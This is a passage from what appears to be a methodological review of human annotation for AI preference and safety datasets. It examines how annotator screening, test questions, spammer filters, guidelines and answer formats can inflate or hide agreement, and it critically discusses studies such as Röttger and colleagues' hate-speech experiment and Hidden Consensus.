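It isn't clear that this screening increased agreement, because untested contractors from the same vendors agreed with one another slightly more than the screened team did. OpenAI made these choices more than four years ago, so they are poor evidence of how developers choose annotators now.

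### Hidden test questions

An entry test shows how people work when they know someone is checking. To see how they work afterwards, requesters hide test questions among the ordinary items. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets out two criteria for choosing these questions in preference annotation: the right answer should be highly certain, and the question should look like all the others.

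Test questions need answers that are certain, because a close call reveals little about an annotator's effort. In one example, the annotator chooses between two long, similar answers to a question about the history of the bed. An annotator who picks either one may have read both or neither. Avoiding close calls also protects people with unusual tastes, who might otherwise fail the test. Test questions should also look like ordinary ones, because annotators who recognise them can read them carefully and skim the rest.

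To find suitable pairs, the researchers use an existing reward model. From its estimate p of the probability that one answer beats the other, they calculate

c = 2 × |½ − p|

which is 0 for a toss-up and 1 when the model is sure. The pairs with the highest c become test questions, ideally a few tens of them and up to about a hundred. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the recorded one for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs.

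This method could pass annotators who use the same shortcut as earlier annotators. If earlier annotators favoured longer answers, the reward model may be most confident about pairs with a large difference in length, and an annotator who looks only at length would then pass. The researchers suggest having experts check the selected pairs. These experts could discard any pair that can be answered correctly from length alone.

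They used Prolific, an online research platform, to test how much the format of test questions matters. Ninety people each chose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were test questions. Anyone who got both test questions right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the test questions looked like the other pairs. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with a note that identified each as an attention check and gave the response to select. The table shows accuracy on the seven remaining pairs.

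| | Passed both test questions | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions look ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Test questions carry an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good annotators from worse ones more clearly, but the evidence is weak. Each person had seven scored pairs, so 11 points is less than one question, and someone clicking at random has a one-in-four chance of passing two test questions. One of the added notes also told people to select an answer that encouraged posting hurtful comments about an ex-partner, so anyone who followed the main instruction and chose the safer answer would have failed.

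The researchers picked the seven other pairs because a reward model predicted the better answer with more than 90% confidence, so these pairs measured accuracy on clear-cut cases rather than disagreement on close ones. Test questions chosen this way wouldn't catch annotators who might read carefully enough to reject an obviously dangerous answer but choose by length when both answers are harmless.

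Test questions also have to stay secret. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues) warns that when requesters reuse a small set, workers flag the questions, and others can spot them in advance with third-party browser plug-ins. The paper cites a rule of thumb from research on estimation tasks, such as guessing prices, that the number of test questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, or about 32 for 1,000 labels.

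### Visible test questions

Hettiachchi and colleagues mainly studied a different approach, in which workers get feedback immediately after each test question. Mechanical Turk workers drew a box around every face in photographs containing up to 14 faces. After a test photograph, they saw the correct boxes next to their own and a score. The score was the area where the two boxes overlapped, divided by the total area they covered, and a missed face counted as zero.

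Average accuracy was 73.7 out of 100 without this feedback and 75.5 when about one photograph in five was a visible test. Accuracy was about the same whether the researchers warned people that they would lose future tasks for poor work or offered them a bonus for good work. The best version reached 79.3. It offered bonuses, showed a running score at the top of the screen, gave extra tests to anyone who failed one, and blocked people who failed three in a row and had a low average.

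Visible tests select workers as well as train them. Many people left after a few tasks when they met these tests, which the researchers regard as a benefit. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning and how much from these departures. The workers also came from a pool that had already qualified for this kind of task. The researchers didn't measure agreement, but boxes that fit the same faces more closely will generally match one another better.

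Workers can learn to trace a face correctly because it has a real outline, but when two chatbot answers differ only in style, the "correct" choice shown to annotators is just the requester's preference. If annotators are shown on every fifth pair that the requester chose the more detailed answer, they will soon learn to choose the more detailed answer in the other four. They may then agree more because they have stopped giving their own view. Hettiachchi and colleagues mention earlier evidence that feedback can bias workers towards the particular examples used, but their own experiment couldn't detect this effect because its tasks had objective answers.

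### Removing people who disagree

Requesters without an answer key can score annotators by how well they agree with one another and drop the lowest scorers. A simple version averages each annotator's kappa with every other annotator. A statistical model called MACE assumes that every item has one correct label and that an annotator either gives that label or is spamming. It then estimates how often each annotator spams.

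Zhang, Mille and colleagues applied MACE to the 276 workers who had skipped their selection procedure. The table shows the results as they raised the minimum score for keeping a worker.

| Workers kept | Tasks still covered | Average workers per task | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 of 30 | 20 | 0.08 |
| 19.2% | 30 of 30 | 2.4 | 0.38 |
| 15.9% | 27 of 30 | 1.9 | 0.47 |
| 7.6% | 18 of 30 | 1.2 | 0.75 |

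The final alpha covers only the 8% of workers whom the model rated most highly, on 60% of the tasks, but a buyer who saw only that figure would probably think the labels were excellent. Since the model infers competence from the pattern of agreement among workers' labels, some of the rise in alpha would have occurred even if the removed workers had been as careful as those who stayed.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, investigated whether such filters remove the right people. They needed datasets in which spammers had already been identified by other means, such as attention checks and manual review, and found only two usable ones among the 22 they considered. One contains 123 people's safety ratings of 350 items, and the other 207 people's answers to 16 questions from Huang and colleagues' survey. Spammers made up 15% of participants in the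 first and 19% in the second.

On the safety ratings, average kappa and MACE classified people better than removing nobody did, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of people, and they did best at around 2–4%. On the survey answers, no filter beat removing nobody. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of people, the average labels moved further from those of the genuine annotators, and the filters generally reduced the variety of answers. CrowdTruth, a method based on Aroyo and Welty's work, reduced variety fastest, even though it is meant to penalise people less for disagreeing about ambiguous items.

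The filters failed because they were designed to catch people who answer erratically. Most real spammers were statistically indistinguishable from everyone else, and the few who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Repeating one answer can produce high agreement. If 70% of people answer "no" to each question, someone who always clicks "no" will match a random honest person 70% of the time, while two honest people will match only 58% of the time. A filter based on raw agreement would therefore remove the honest people first. Kappa gives the person who always clicks "no" a score of zero, which is still higher than the negative score of someone who disagrees with the others more often than chance would predict.

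Tests with simulated spammers showed the same pattern. All three methods were fairly good at identifying spammers who clicked at random. When the spammers always gave the most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed to identify them in either dataset, and MACE identified them only in the safety ratings.

Two datasets are a narrow basis for a rule such as "remove no more than 5%", and the right limit must depend on how many spammers there are. Repeated cuts also add up. A project that drops its lowest-scoring 5% every week for six weeks loses 26% of its original annotators, even if they all do good work.

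*NUTMEG* (2025) instead presents a method that models disagreement by estimating separate correct labels for different groups of annotators. In simulations where a minority supplied only a quarter as much data as the majority, the method recovered both groups' labels. Standard methods became less accurate for the minority as the groups disagreed more often, and could make careful annotators look like poor ones. But when very few people from the minority label an item, the new method can't reliably tell their disagreement from spam.

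Munir and colleagues argue that high agreement scores require removing divergent annotators or labels. This fairly describes the MACE results, where alpha passed 0.7 only after more than nine in ten workers had been removed. It is not true in general, since people can agree on an easy question without any removals.

### The case for screening

Without screening, careless answers can hide the differences of opinion that a requester wants to preserve. Suppose 80% of one group of annotators and 40% of another prefer the more detailed of two answers. If half the labels from each group are random clicks, the recorded shares are 65% and 45%. The difference shrinks from 40 points to 20, and the requester needs about four times as many labels to detect it.

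Huang and colleagues sought responses from workers whom strict filters might exclude, and had to discard 59 of the 207 they received as spam or incomplete. In the entry test by Zhang, Mille and colleagues, excluding people who failed the attention check raised average alpha from 0.25 to 0.41. That gain seems legitimate because the check tested only whether people had read the instruction, not what they thought of the summaries.

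Fleisig and colleagues recommend using similar evidence alongside labels, including test questions with unambiguous answers and records of how long people take. Timing has its own problems. Zhang, Mille and colleagues found that one worker who agreed poorly with the others usually submitted ratings too quickly to have read the article, assuming a reading speed of 130 words a minute. Removing the worker raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.45. But 130 words a minute is slow, so a fast reader could have looked equally suspicious. Minimum times are also easy to get around. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 41.5% of respondents said they spend the extra minutes on other things when a task has a minimum time.

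Requesters could at least save the labels they filter out. When Fleisig and colleagues asked other researchers for unfiltered data, they found that the responses marked as spam had often been lost. Without those responses, no one can check whether the workers who gave them were careless or disagreed with the other annotators.

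## Written guidelines

Written guidelines can raise agreement among the same annotators by changing the question each one answers, whereas screening raises it by changing who supplies the labels.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways to set up an annotation task. In descriptive annotation, people give their own view, and the resulting dataset works like a very detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, the dataset's creators choose one view, write it down and ask annotators to apply it whatever they think themselves. A researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

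Röttger and colleagues argue that a project should pick one of the two approaches, though they don't consider either better. Most datasets in their field had followed neither, so the labels didn't reflect a range of beliefs or a single belief applied consistently.

The choice also affects what disagreement means. When annotators split on a prescriptive task, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and the project can fix either problem. When they split on a descriptive task, they may hold different beliefs, or one of them may have made a mistake. For descriptive tasks, a coefficient such as kappa can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how good the labels are.

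### The hate-speech experiment

Röttger and colleagues ran an experiment to illustrate the difference. They recruited 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the UK, paid them at least £16 an hour and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts, in the same order, as hateful or not hateful.

The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and was told to ignore what other people might think. The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a link to detailed guidelines and a request to set their own feelings aside. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but saw only a short definition. To count as hate speech, a post had to be abusive and target a protected group, or someone for belonging to one.

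| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

If 20 people split 17–3 on a post, 73% of the possible pairs agree, so the descriptive and control groups agreed about as much as if every post had split that way. The prescriptive group's average agreement was so high that the votes on at least two-thirds of the posts must have been unanimous or 19–1.

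Every group had the same posts, worker pool and pay, so the prescriptive group's extra 20 points of agreement fit the definition of artificial consensus. The experiment is unusually good evidence because it changed the instructions and measured agreement directly. A buyer who saw only the kappa of 0.78 could not have known that similar people, asked for their own opinions, reached 0.20.

The size of the effect depends on the posts, however. Röttger and colleagues deliberately sampled posts on which three earlier annotators had split 2–1. Nearly everyone would label many ordinary posts the same way without any rules, so guidelines would raise agreement less on a sample of those. The control group's prompt, as printed in the paper, also lacks the prescriptive group's request to set feelings aside. The guidelines probably account for most of the gap between the two groups, but the experiment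 can't separate their effect from that of the request.

### One rule and one contested answer

Suppose a user who is translating an old novel asks a chatbot what a word means. The word is a slur, and the chatbot prints it while explaining its history. Ten annotators label the answer as harmful or not harmful. Six see a useful explanation, while four think a chatbot should never print the word. The table shows what they would record under three instructions, if they all comply.

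| Instruction | Label it harmful | Label it not harmful | Pairs of annotators who agree | Personally think it harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use your own judgement | 4 | 6 | 21 of 45 | 4 |
| Treat any slur as harmful | 10 | 0 | 45 of 45 | 4 |
| A slur quoted to explain it is not harmful | 0 | 10 | 45 of 45 | 4 |

Both rules produce unanimous labels from annotators who still disagree. Under the first rule, most of the annotators disagree with the label they all give. Two companies could hire these same ten people, adopt opposite rules and both report perfect agreement.

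The choice of rule would also affect a reward model. Suppose annotators compare the chatbot's answer with one that explains the word without printing it, and they split 6–4 as before, each preferring the answer they consider less objectionable. A reward model trained on their own judgements would score the answer that prints the word about 0.4 higher. A model trained on labels that follow the first rule would score the other answer higher, by a margin that kept growing during training.

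Rules can also change some people's opinions. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, asked two groups of internet users whether messages were hate speech, whether they should be banned and how offensive they were. One group read a definition of hate speech first, and its members' own opinions moved partway towards that definition. So the final column of the table might not stay at exactly four. But even if a rule persuades people, their agreement still depends on someone choosing to show it to them.

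### Revising the rules until people agree

Projects usually develop detailed guidelines through repeated rounds of labeling and revision. A few annotators label a pilot batch, and the project's managers measure agreement and read the items the annotators disagreed on. For each recurring kind of disagreement, the managers add a rule, a definition or an example. The annotators study the revised guidelines, sometimes take a test on them, and label another batch. The managers repeat this process until agreement is high enough.

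In *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025), annotators looked for "lazy thinking" in reviews of research papers, such as dismissing a paper for a superficial reason. In the first round, they used one existing set of reviewing guidelines and reached a kappa of 0.31. Kappa rose to 0.38 when the researchers added a second set of guidelines, and to 0.52 when they added examples of each kind of lazy thinking. The researchers treated substantial agreement as the sign that the guidelines were precise enough.

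They also gave the three versions to annotators who hadn't helped develop them, and got kappas of 0.32, 0.36 and 0.48. This is a useful check because people who discuss every disagreement can come to share an understanding that isn't in the written guidelines. Here most of the agreement seems to have come from the text, although practice may explain part of the rise if both groups used the versions in order.

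In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement on whether a text was stigmatising fell to 39% when a new annotator joined in the third round, compared with 66% across all rounds. The newcomer found stigma in 67% of the items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30% and 25%. The returning annotators may have learned from each other what to ignore, or the newcomer may have had a lower threshold for calling a text stigmatising, but one newcomer is too few to tell which.

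Agreement also depends on the kind of rule. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), three annotators searched for enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.018 on the first training set to 0.454 on the third. The sharpest rise followed a rule that narrowed the task to controversial content. Such a rule can raise agreement without making anyone better at recognising an enthymeme, because it gives annotators a shared reason to set some passages aside.

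The researchers also found that one annotator's work was inconsistent, particularly towards the end of each set, which suggested tiredness or overload. No rule would have fixed this, and they left the annotator out of the final phase.

AI models may make it much cheaper to revise guidelines repeatedly. *Automating Annotation Guideline Improvements using LLMs* (2025) reports that agreement rose from 0.593 to 0.84 after models were used to improve the guidelines for WNUT-17, a dataset for finding names in noisy text. It also found this faster and cheaper than using crowd workers, so a project could afford many more rounds.

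The loop tests rules only by whether annotators agree when they use them, and extra rounds won't fix that weakness. Both rules about the slur would pass equally well. The loop probably also favours rules about things that are easy to see. Annotators can check whether an answer contains a slur much more reliably than they can judge whether it is demeaning, so a manager who wants a higher kappa has a reason to replace the second question with the first. The guideline then has the same effect as a shared shortcut, except that annotators are instructed to follow it.

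### Copying the instructions

Guidelines can also influence annotators in ways nobody intended. Hansen and Søgaard (2021), in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, traced the word "like" through a dataset of conversations about films, in which people played a digital assistant. More than half the sentences in the assistants' guidelines contained some form of the word. The assistants used it in their opening turn in 72% of the conversations, and when they did, 58% of users repeated it in their first reply.

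"Like" is a common word, so Hansen and Søgaard also ran a small experiment. They asked crowd workers to imagine answering a question about films and collected 40 responses for each of the verbs "like", "love" and "prefer". People were much more likely to use whichever verb the question contained.

Their second case is weaker. In another dataset, assistants helped users book cinema tickets. Half the guidelines named the film before the city, and the other half reversed the order. The film came up before the city in 75% of conversations under the first version and 57% under the second. But the theatre came up after both about as often under either version, though one listed it last and the other first. The order of the instructions evidently mattered less than the order in which people naturally discuss a trip to the cinema.

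Examples seem to have a stronger effect. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 benchmarks for which crowd workers had written questions or similar items after reading a few examples. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one obvious word pattern, and about 61% of the items workers wrote contained it too. For one set of questions about event duration, every example used "how long", and so did 88% of the test questions.

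Parmar and colleagues compared items collected with and without examples for two of the benchmarks, to check whether the pattern was simply the natural way to ask such questions. The pattern was substantially less common when workers had seen no examples. Providing more examples didn't necessarily help. In five datasets with relatively many examples, the pattern was even more common in the workers' items than in the instructions.

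Both papers concern what people write, and neither measured agreement on labels, but annotators who compare chatbot answers also learn from examples. If every "better" answer in the guidelines has bullet points, some annotators may conclude that bullet points make an answer better, and they will agree with one another because of a pattern the developer didn't mean to teach. The examples added in the last round of the peer-review project raised kappa by 0.14, and either better understanding or imitation of the examples could explain that gain. A project could test for imitation by giving two groups the same rules with different examples. If annotators agree more within each group than across groups, they have learned the examples more than the rules.

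### Recording which rule each label relied on

Two annotators can give an item the same label while applying different rules. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) proposes having annotators record the guideline that fits an item instead of the label. The project then converts guidelines into labels using a table that the annotators never see, so they can't choose a label first and then look for a guideline to justify it.

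They tried this with four annotators, 200 sentences from news articles and 12 guidelines, five for subjective sentences and seven for objective ones. One pair of annotators labelled the sentences in the usual way and reached an alpha of 0.54 on the first hundred and 0.62 on the second. The other pair recorded guidelines instead of labels. Their alphas were 0.46 and 0.58 when the guidelines were converted to labels, but only 0.29 and 0.39 on the guidelines.

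The second pair of annotators chose different guidelines, or different sets of them, in 115 cases, but their choices still led to the same label in 66 of those cases (57%). If each case was a separate sentence, their labels matched on 151 of the 200 sentences, and they had relied on different guidelines for 44% of those matches. Some of the 66 matches were probably luck. If two people pick different guidelines at random from a list with five for one label and seven for the other, their labels will match 47% of the time, not far below the 57% in the study.

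Annotators in the first pair reported that they increasingly used their own criteria and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. They may have absorbed the rules by then or drifted away from them, and their labels can't show which. So even in prescriptive annotation, which is meant to make annotators apply the guidelines, agreement on labels is imperfect evidence that they did.

The pair who recorded guidelines provided more information but took about 150 minutes per hundred sentences, compared with about 60 for the other pair. Annotators on a piece rate would need two and a half times the pay per item to earn the same hourly wage. Only one pair used each method, so the study's results could also reflect differences between the individuals.

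### A policy is not a survey

High agreement under a strict guideline is good evidence that people can apply a policy consistently, which is a reasonable goal. Two driving examiners, for example, should fail the same learners whatever they think of the speed limit. Written rules also have an advantage over unwritten ones, as Röttger and colleagues point out, because outsiders can read and object to them if the developer publishes them.

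It is a mistake to present that agreement as evidence of what annotators, or people in general, value. The prescriptive group in the hate-speech experiment had explicit instructions to ignore their feelings, so their labels can't record those feelings. If a developer based its guidelines on a wide public consultation, the consultation is the evidence of shared values, and the annotators' agreement adds only that the guidelines were clear enough to apply. Compliance does show that annotators didn't object to a rule strongly enough to refuse to follow it, but people often apply rules at work that they mildly dislike.

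Many preference datasets mix the two kinds of task, which makes them harder to interpret. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes how annotators have to decide what broad principles such as "avoid harm" and "respect free speech" mean in each case and which comes first. Anthropic says it gave annotators even more discretion for an early dataset, largely letting crowd workers use their own intuitions about what was helpful and harmful.

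In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this freedom in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset and in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. They took 21 principles from an earlier project and had GPT-4o judge which of two answers each principle favoured. The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs. When at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, human annotators still chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

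Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. That seems too strong, since the principles weren't part of the annotators' instructions and GPT-4o may have misjudged what the principles required. But the result does show how poorly a list of principles written elsewhere can describe what annotators were doing.

Their analysis also ranked the principles. When principles conflicted in Anthropic's data, the human labels rarely matched "be helpful" or "protect free speech". Buyl and colleagues note that this part of the dataset was about avoiding harm, so the result is weak evidence that the annotators cared little about either principle. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for overall preference, helpfulness and safety. Compared with the ranking inferred from the overall labels, the helpfulness ranking reversed 26% of pairs of principles and the safety ranking reversed 32%. Much of the apparent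 hierarchy of values therefore depends on which question the annotators were answering.

Asking annotators for their own opinions doesn't automatically produce a survey of values. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's beliefs about a single item would take dozens or even hundreds of annotators from that population. They cite one study that collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 items.

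### Rules that cause disagreement

Guidelines can also lower agreement for reasons unrelated to values, the simplest being that a rule is too vague to determine the label. In the hate-speech experiment, agreement was as low with the short definition as with no definition. Ross and colleagues also found that showing people a definition didn't make their labels more reliable, and concluded that annotators needed more detailed instructions.

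In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) looked for the specific rules that cause disagreement. Their task was to sort sentences from sales documents by the kind of benefit they offered a buyer. Five AI models answered nine yes-or-no questions about each of 4,699 sentences. One question was whether a sentence described a mandatory requirement. Among the sentences for which at least one model said yes, the models split 3–2 in either direction on 38% and all said yes on only 20%. For a question about perceived quality, the figures were 23% and 45%.

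Rair and colleagues think the word "mandatory" was the problem, because it could mean required by law, by a contract or just to make the product work. Two annotators who settle on different meanings will disagree even if they share every relevant value, and adding one sentence to the guidelines could resolve the disagreement.

Overlapping categories caused a different problem. A sentence about software that frees a team from processing data could be about efficiency, staff wellbeing or compliance, but annotators had to choose one. Nearly 45% of the sentences that fitted any category fitted at least two. Five human experts chose categories for a sample and split most often between performance and user experience, the two categories that the models most often found together. The experts didn't answer the nine questions, so their labels support the finding about overlap better than the one about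 "mandatory".

Rules that change quickly can do even more damage. Suppose a developer first wants annotators to prefer answers with safety warnings, then finds the warnings annoying and reverses the rule. Half the labels come from annotators still using the old version, and everyone follows their own version 95% of the time. Where only one answer has a warning, two annotators with the same version agree on about 90% of pairs, and two with different versions agree on fewer than 10%. Overall agreement on these pairs is 50%, which looks like deep public division over safety warnings. Even if only a fifth of the labels come from the old version, agreement is about 65%.

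A project can detect this by storing the guideline version with every label and calculating agreement separately for each version. Ruggeri and colleagues point out that each revision may also require people to relabel data, and that recording which guideline each label relied on could reduce this work. If the developer changes only the rule about warnings, annotators need to revisit just the items that relied on it.

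## Answer formats and AI-suggested answers

An annotator can record only the answers the screen allows. If she finds the two necklace answers equally good but the only buttons are "A" and "B", she has to choose one, and the dataset records a preference she doesn't have. Other formats let her call a tie, say that she is unsure, skip the pair, mark how strong her preference is or rate each answer separately. The format can therefore raise or lower measured agreement even when annotators' opinions stay the same.

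### Forced choices and ties

Imagine 100 annotators, of whom 30 prefer the longer of two answers, 20 prefer the shorter one and 50 have no preference.

| Format | Longer | Shorter | Tie | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie allowed | 30 | 20 | 50 | 38% |
| Forced choice, undecided people pick at random | 55 | 45 | – | 50.5% |
| Forced choice, undecided people pick the longer answer | 80 | 20 | – | 68% |

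The rise in agreement from 38% to 50.5% means little, because annotators agree by chance more often with two options than with three. The further rise to 68% comes from annotators using the same shortcut, and correcting for chance wouldn't remove it.

A forced choice can also hide agreement. If 90 of the 100 had no preference and the rest split evenly, annotators with a tie button would agree about 82% of the time. Without it, they would agree half the time if the undecided picked at random, and a buyer would see deep division even though nearly everyone was indifferent. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) treats several votes for a tie as shared indifference, not disagreement.

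Buyl and colleagues note that few human preference datasets record indifference, because a tie seems to carry no useful information. It does carry some, since it suggests that the two answers deserve similar scores. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, used an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that can learn from ties:

P(tie) = ν e^((r_A + r_B)/2) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + ν e^((r_A + r_B)/2))

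Here ν represents how readily people call a tie. If ν is 1, two answers with equal scores tie a third of the time, and two whose scores differ by 4 tie about 12% of the time. Each recorded tie therefore pulls the two scores together.

A tie option doesn't help much if annotators feel they shouldn't use it. The instructions in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) told annotators to use it "very, very rarely", which brings the task close to a forced choice. Annotators also differ in how often they choose a tie. When Zhao and colleagues had 15 specialists compare Chinese paintings, individual tie rates ranged from zero to 25.7%.

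### What a single choice conceals

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examine tasks in which a rater may find more than one option reasonable. For example, two groups of 100 people might be asked whether a chatbot's answer is toxic, with "yes" and "no" as the options. In the first group, 60 people think only "yes" is reasonable and 40 think only "no" is. In the second, 20 think only "yes" is reasonable and 80 could accept either, and half of those 80 choose "yes". Both groups split 60–40, with 52% agreement, even though everyone in the second group could accept "yes".

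Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal which group a project has, even if nobody makes a mistake, unless the options cover every combination that people might find reasonable. Adding "maybe" for people who could accept either answer would be enough here. Forcing people to choose can also lower agreement. In a study by Rair and colleagues, for example, experts who had to choose among overlapping categories reached a kappa of only about 0.28.

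*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) cites survey research in which people asked to select every option that applied tended to pick the first plausible one and give little thought to the rest. The paper's own annotators instead had to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each option.

### Hidden Consensus

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a similar format for chatbot answers. Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers written by AI models, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a reason. The instructions said there was no single correct answer and that participants could accept any number of answers, including none.

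On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers had majority support, meaning that two or more of the three participants accepted each one. Another 21 prompts had exactly one such answer, and one had none. For a prompt about a village proverb, all three participants accepted an answer that gave practical cultural advice, and two also accepted one that interpreted the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult. A project that keeps only the most widely accepted answer would discard the second one.

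Picking a single winner for each prompt also made some answers look much less popular than they were. Answers in position C won only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73. Answers in position A won 57 and had majority support on 79, while those in position B won 36 and had majority support on 80. But 44 prompts had no unique winner, so the win counts depend heavily on how the researchers broke ties. Always choosing the first tied answer would favour A.

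The 79% figure is weaker evidence of shared views than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each judgement were an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, at least two of three people would accept a given answer 72% of the time, and at least two of the three answers would reach that threshold on 80% of prompts. The stricter count is also close to chance. On 23 prompts (21%), all three people accepted the same two or more answers, and independent draws would give about 18%. The results show that people often accept several answers, but not that they agree on which ones. The written reasons are better evidence that participants were judging the answers and not just being generous.

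The sample was also small. The researchers selected 44 of the 53 people who registered, and 20 remained after the task and the quality checks. Majorities of three are unreliable too. If only 40% of people would accept an answer, at least two of three people will still accept it 35% of the time. Chua and colleagues think 79% is probably an underestimate, since they assigned prompts at random and some participants may have lacked the relevant regional or ethnic background, but chance majorities could just as easily have made it too high.

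Chua and colleagues argue that forcing people to choose one answer may create the agreement it appears to measure. That is plausible, but their study had no forced-choice group to test it. People who accept two answers may still prefer one, so a forced-choice group might have agreed strongly on the best answer or hardly at all. Randomly assigning half the participants to pick one answer would have shown which.

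### Comparisons, ratings and scales

A project can also have annotators score each answer separately, then infer from the scores which one they prefer. The main difficulty is that people use scales differently. If one person scores two answers 4 and 3 and another scores them 3 and 2, they agree on the order but on neither score.

Zhao and colleagues had five experts in each of three categories of painting score works from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition, then compare the same works in pairs. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and all five gave the same score only 5.7% of the time. To compare the two formats more fairly, the researchers converted the scores into wins and ties on the same pairs.

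| Measure on identical pairs | Direct comparison | Inferred from ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All five experts agree | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.37 | 0.31 |

The difference fits the definition of artificial consensus because only the format changed. However, the most likely explanation is benign, since experts don't need to share a scale to compare two paintings. Experts also always gave ratings first, so they knew the paintings better when they compared them. The comparisons took about 108 hours in total and the ratings about 7, which may matter more to a buyer of annotations than the gain in kappa.

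The two formats can also favour different chatbot answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected human ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs, and the results matched on only 41%. On another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and on the remaining 14% they picked opposite winners. Some of the mismatch was ordinary disagreement between people, since one person's comparison matched the verdict of three others only 63% of the time, even with half credit when just one side chose "equal".

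A graded scale lets annotators show that a preference is weak. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is tiny, but it suggests that recording both ratings simply as a win, as developers commonly do, loses useful information about which preferences may not last.

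### The same tweets on different screens

The order and grouping of questions can affect labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout, and everyone read the same definitions.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
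|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators assigned the fewest labels of either kind on the single screen, where they selected whichever labels applied. This fits the finding that people don't fully consider every item on such a list. In the last two layouts, each label was less common when its question came second, perhaps because people were tired by then. Kern and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

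These shifts change raw agreement even if nobody reads more carefully. Two people labelling hate speech at random would agree 61% of the time at the single-screen rate and 55% of the time at the fourth layout's rate.

Kern and colleagues also compared the most common label for each tweet across layouts. Krippendorff's alpha between pairs of layouts ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. These figures exaggerate the effect of layout because different people worked in each one. Two groups of three annotators would have disagreed on some tweets even with the same layout, and the experiment didn't repeat any layout to measure how often. Models trained on the five sets of labels performed similarly, with balanced accuracy between 0.77 and 0.80 for offensive language.

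Task design can also bring out differences between annotators. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) gave two groups the same 30 items and prompted one of them to draw on their lived experience. Alpha was 0.066 with the prompts and 0.111 without them. Labels also varied more with the prompts, with an entropy of 2.05 bits compared with 1.88. Part of the entropy gap may be an artefact, because the prompted group supplied about 20 labels per item and the other about 15, and measured entropy tends to rise with the number of labels. Agreement was very low even without the prompts, so they can't have been the main reason people differed.

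### "Unsure" and "skip"

An "unsure" or "skip" button lets annotators leave items they can't judge. In *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026), ten annotators each saw 2,999 consumer complaints and could decline to classify them. They answered 97% of the time on the tenth of complaints that were easiest for a model and 83% of the time on the hardest tenth.

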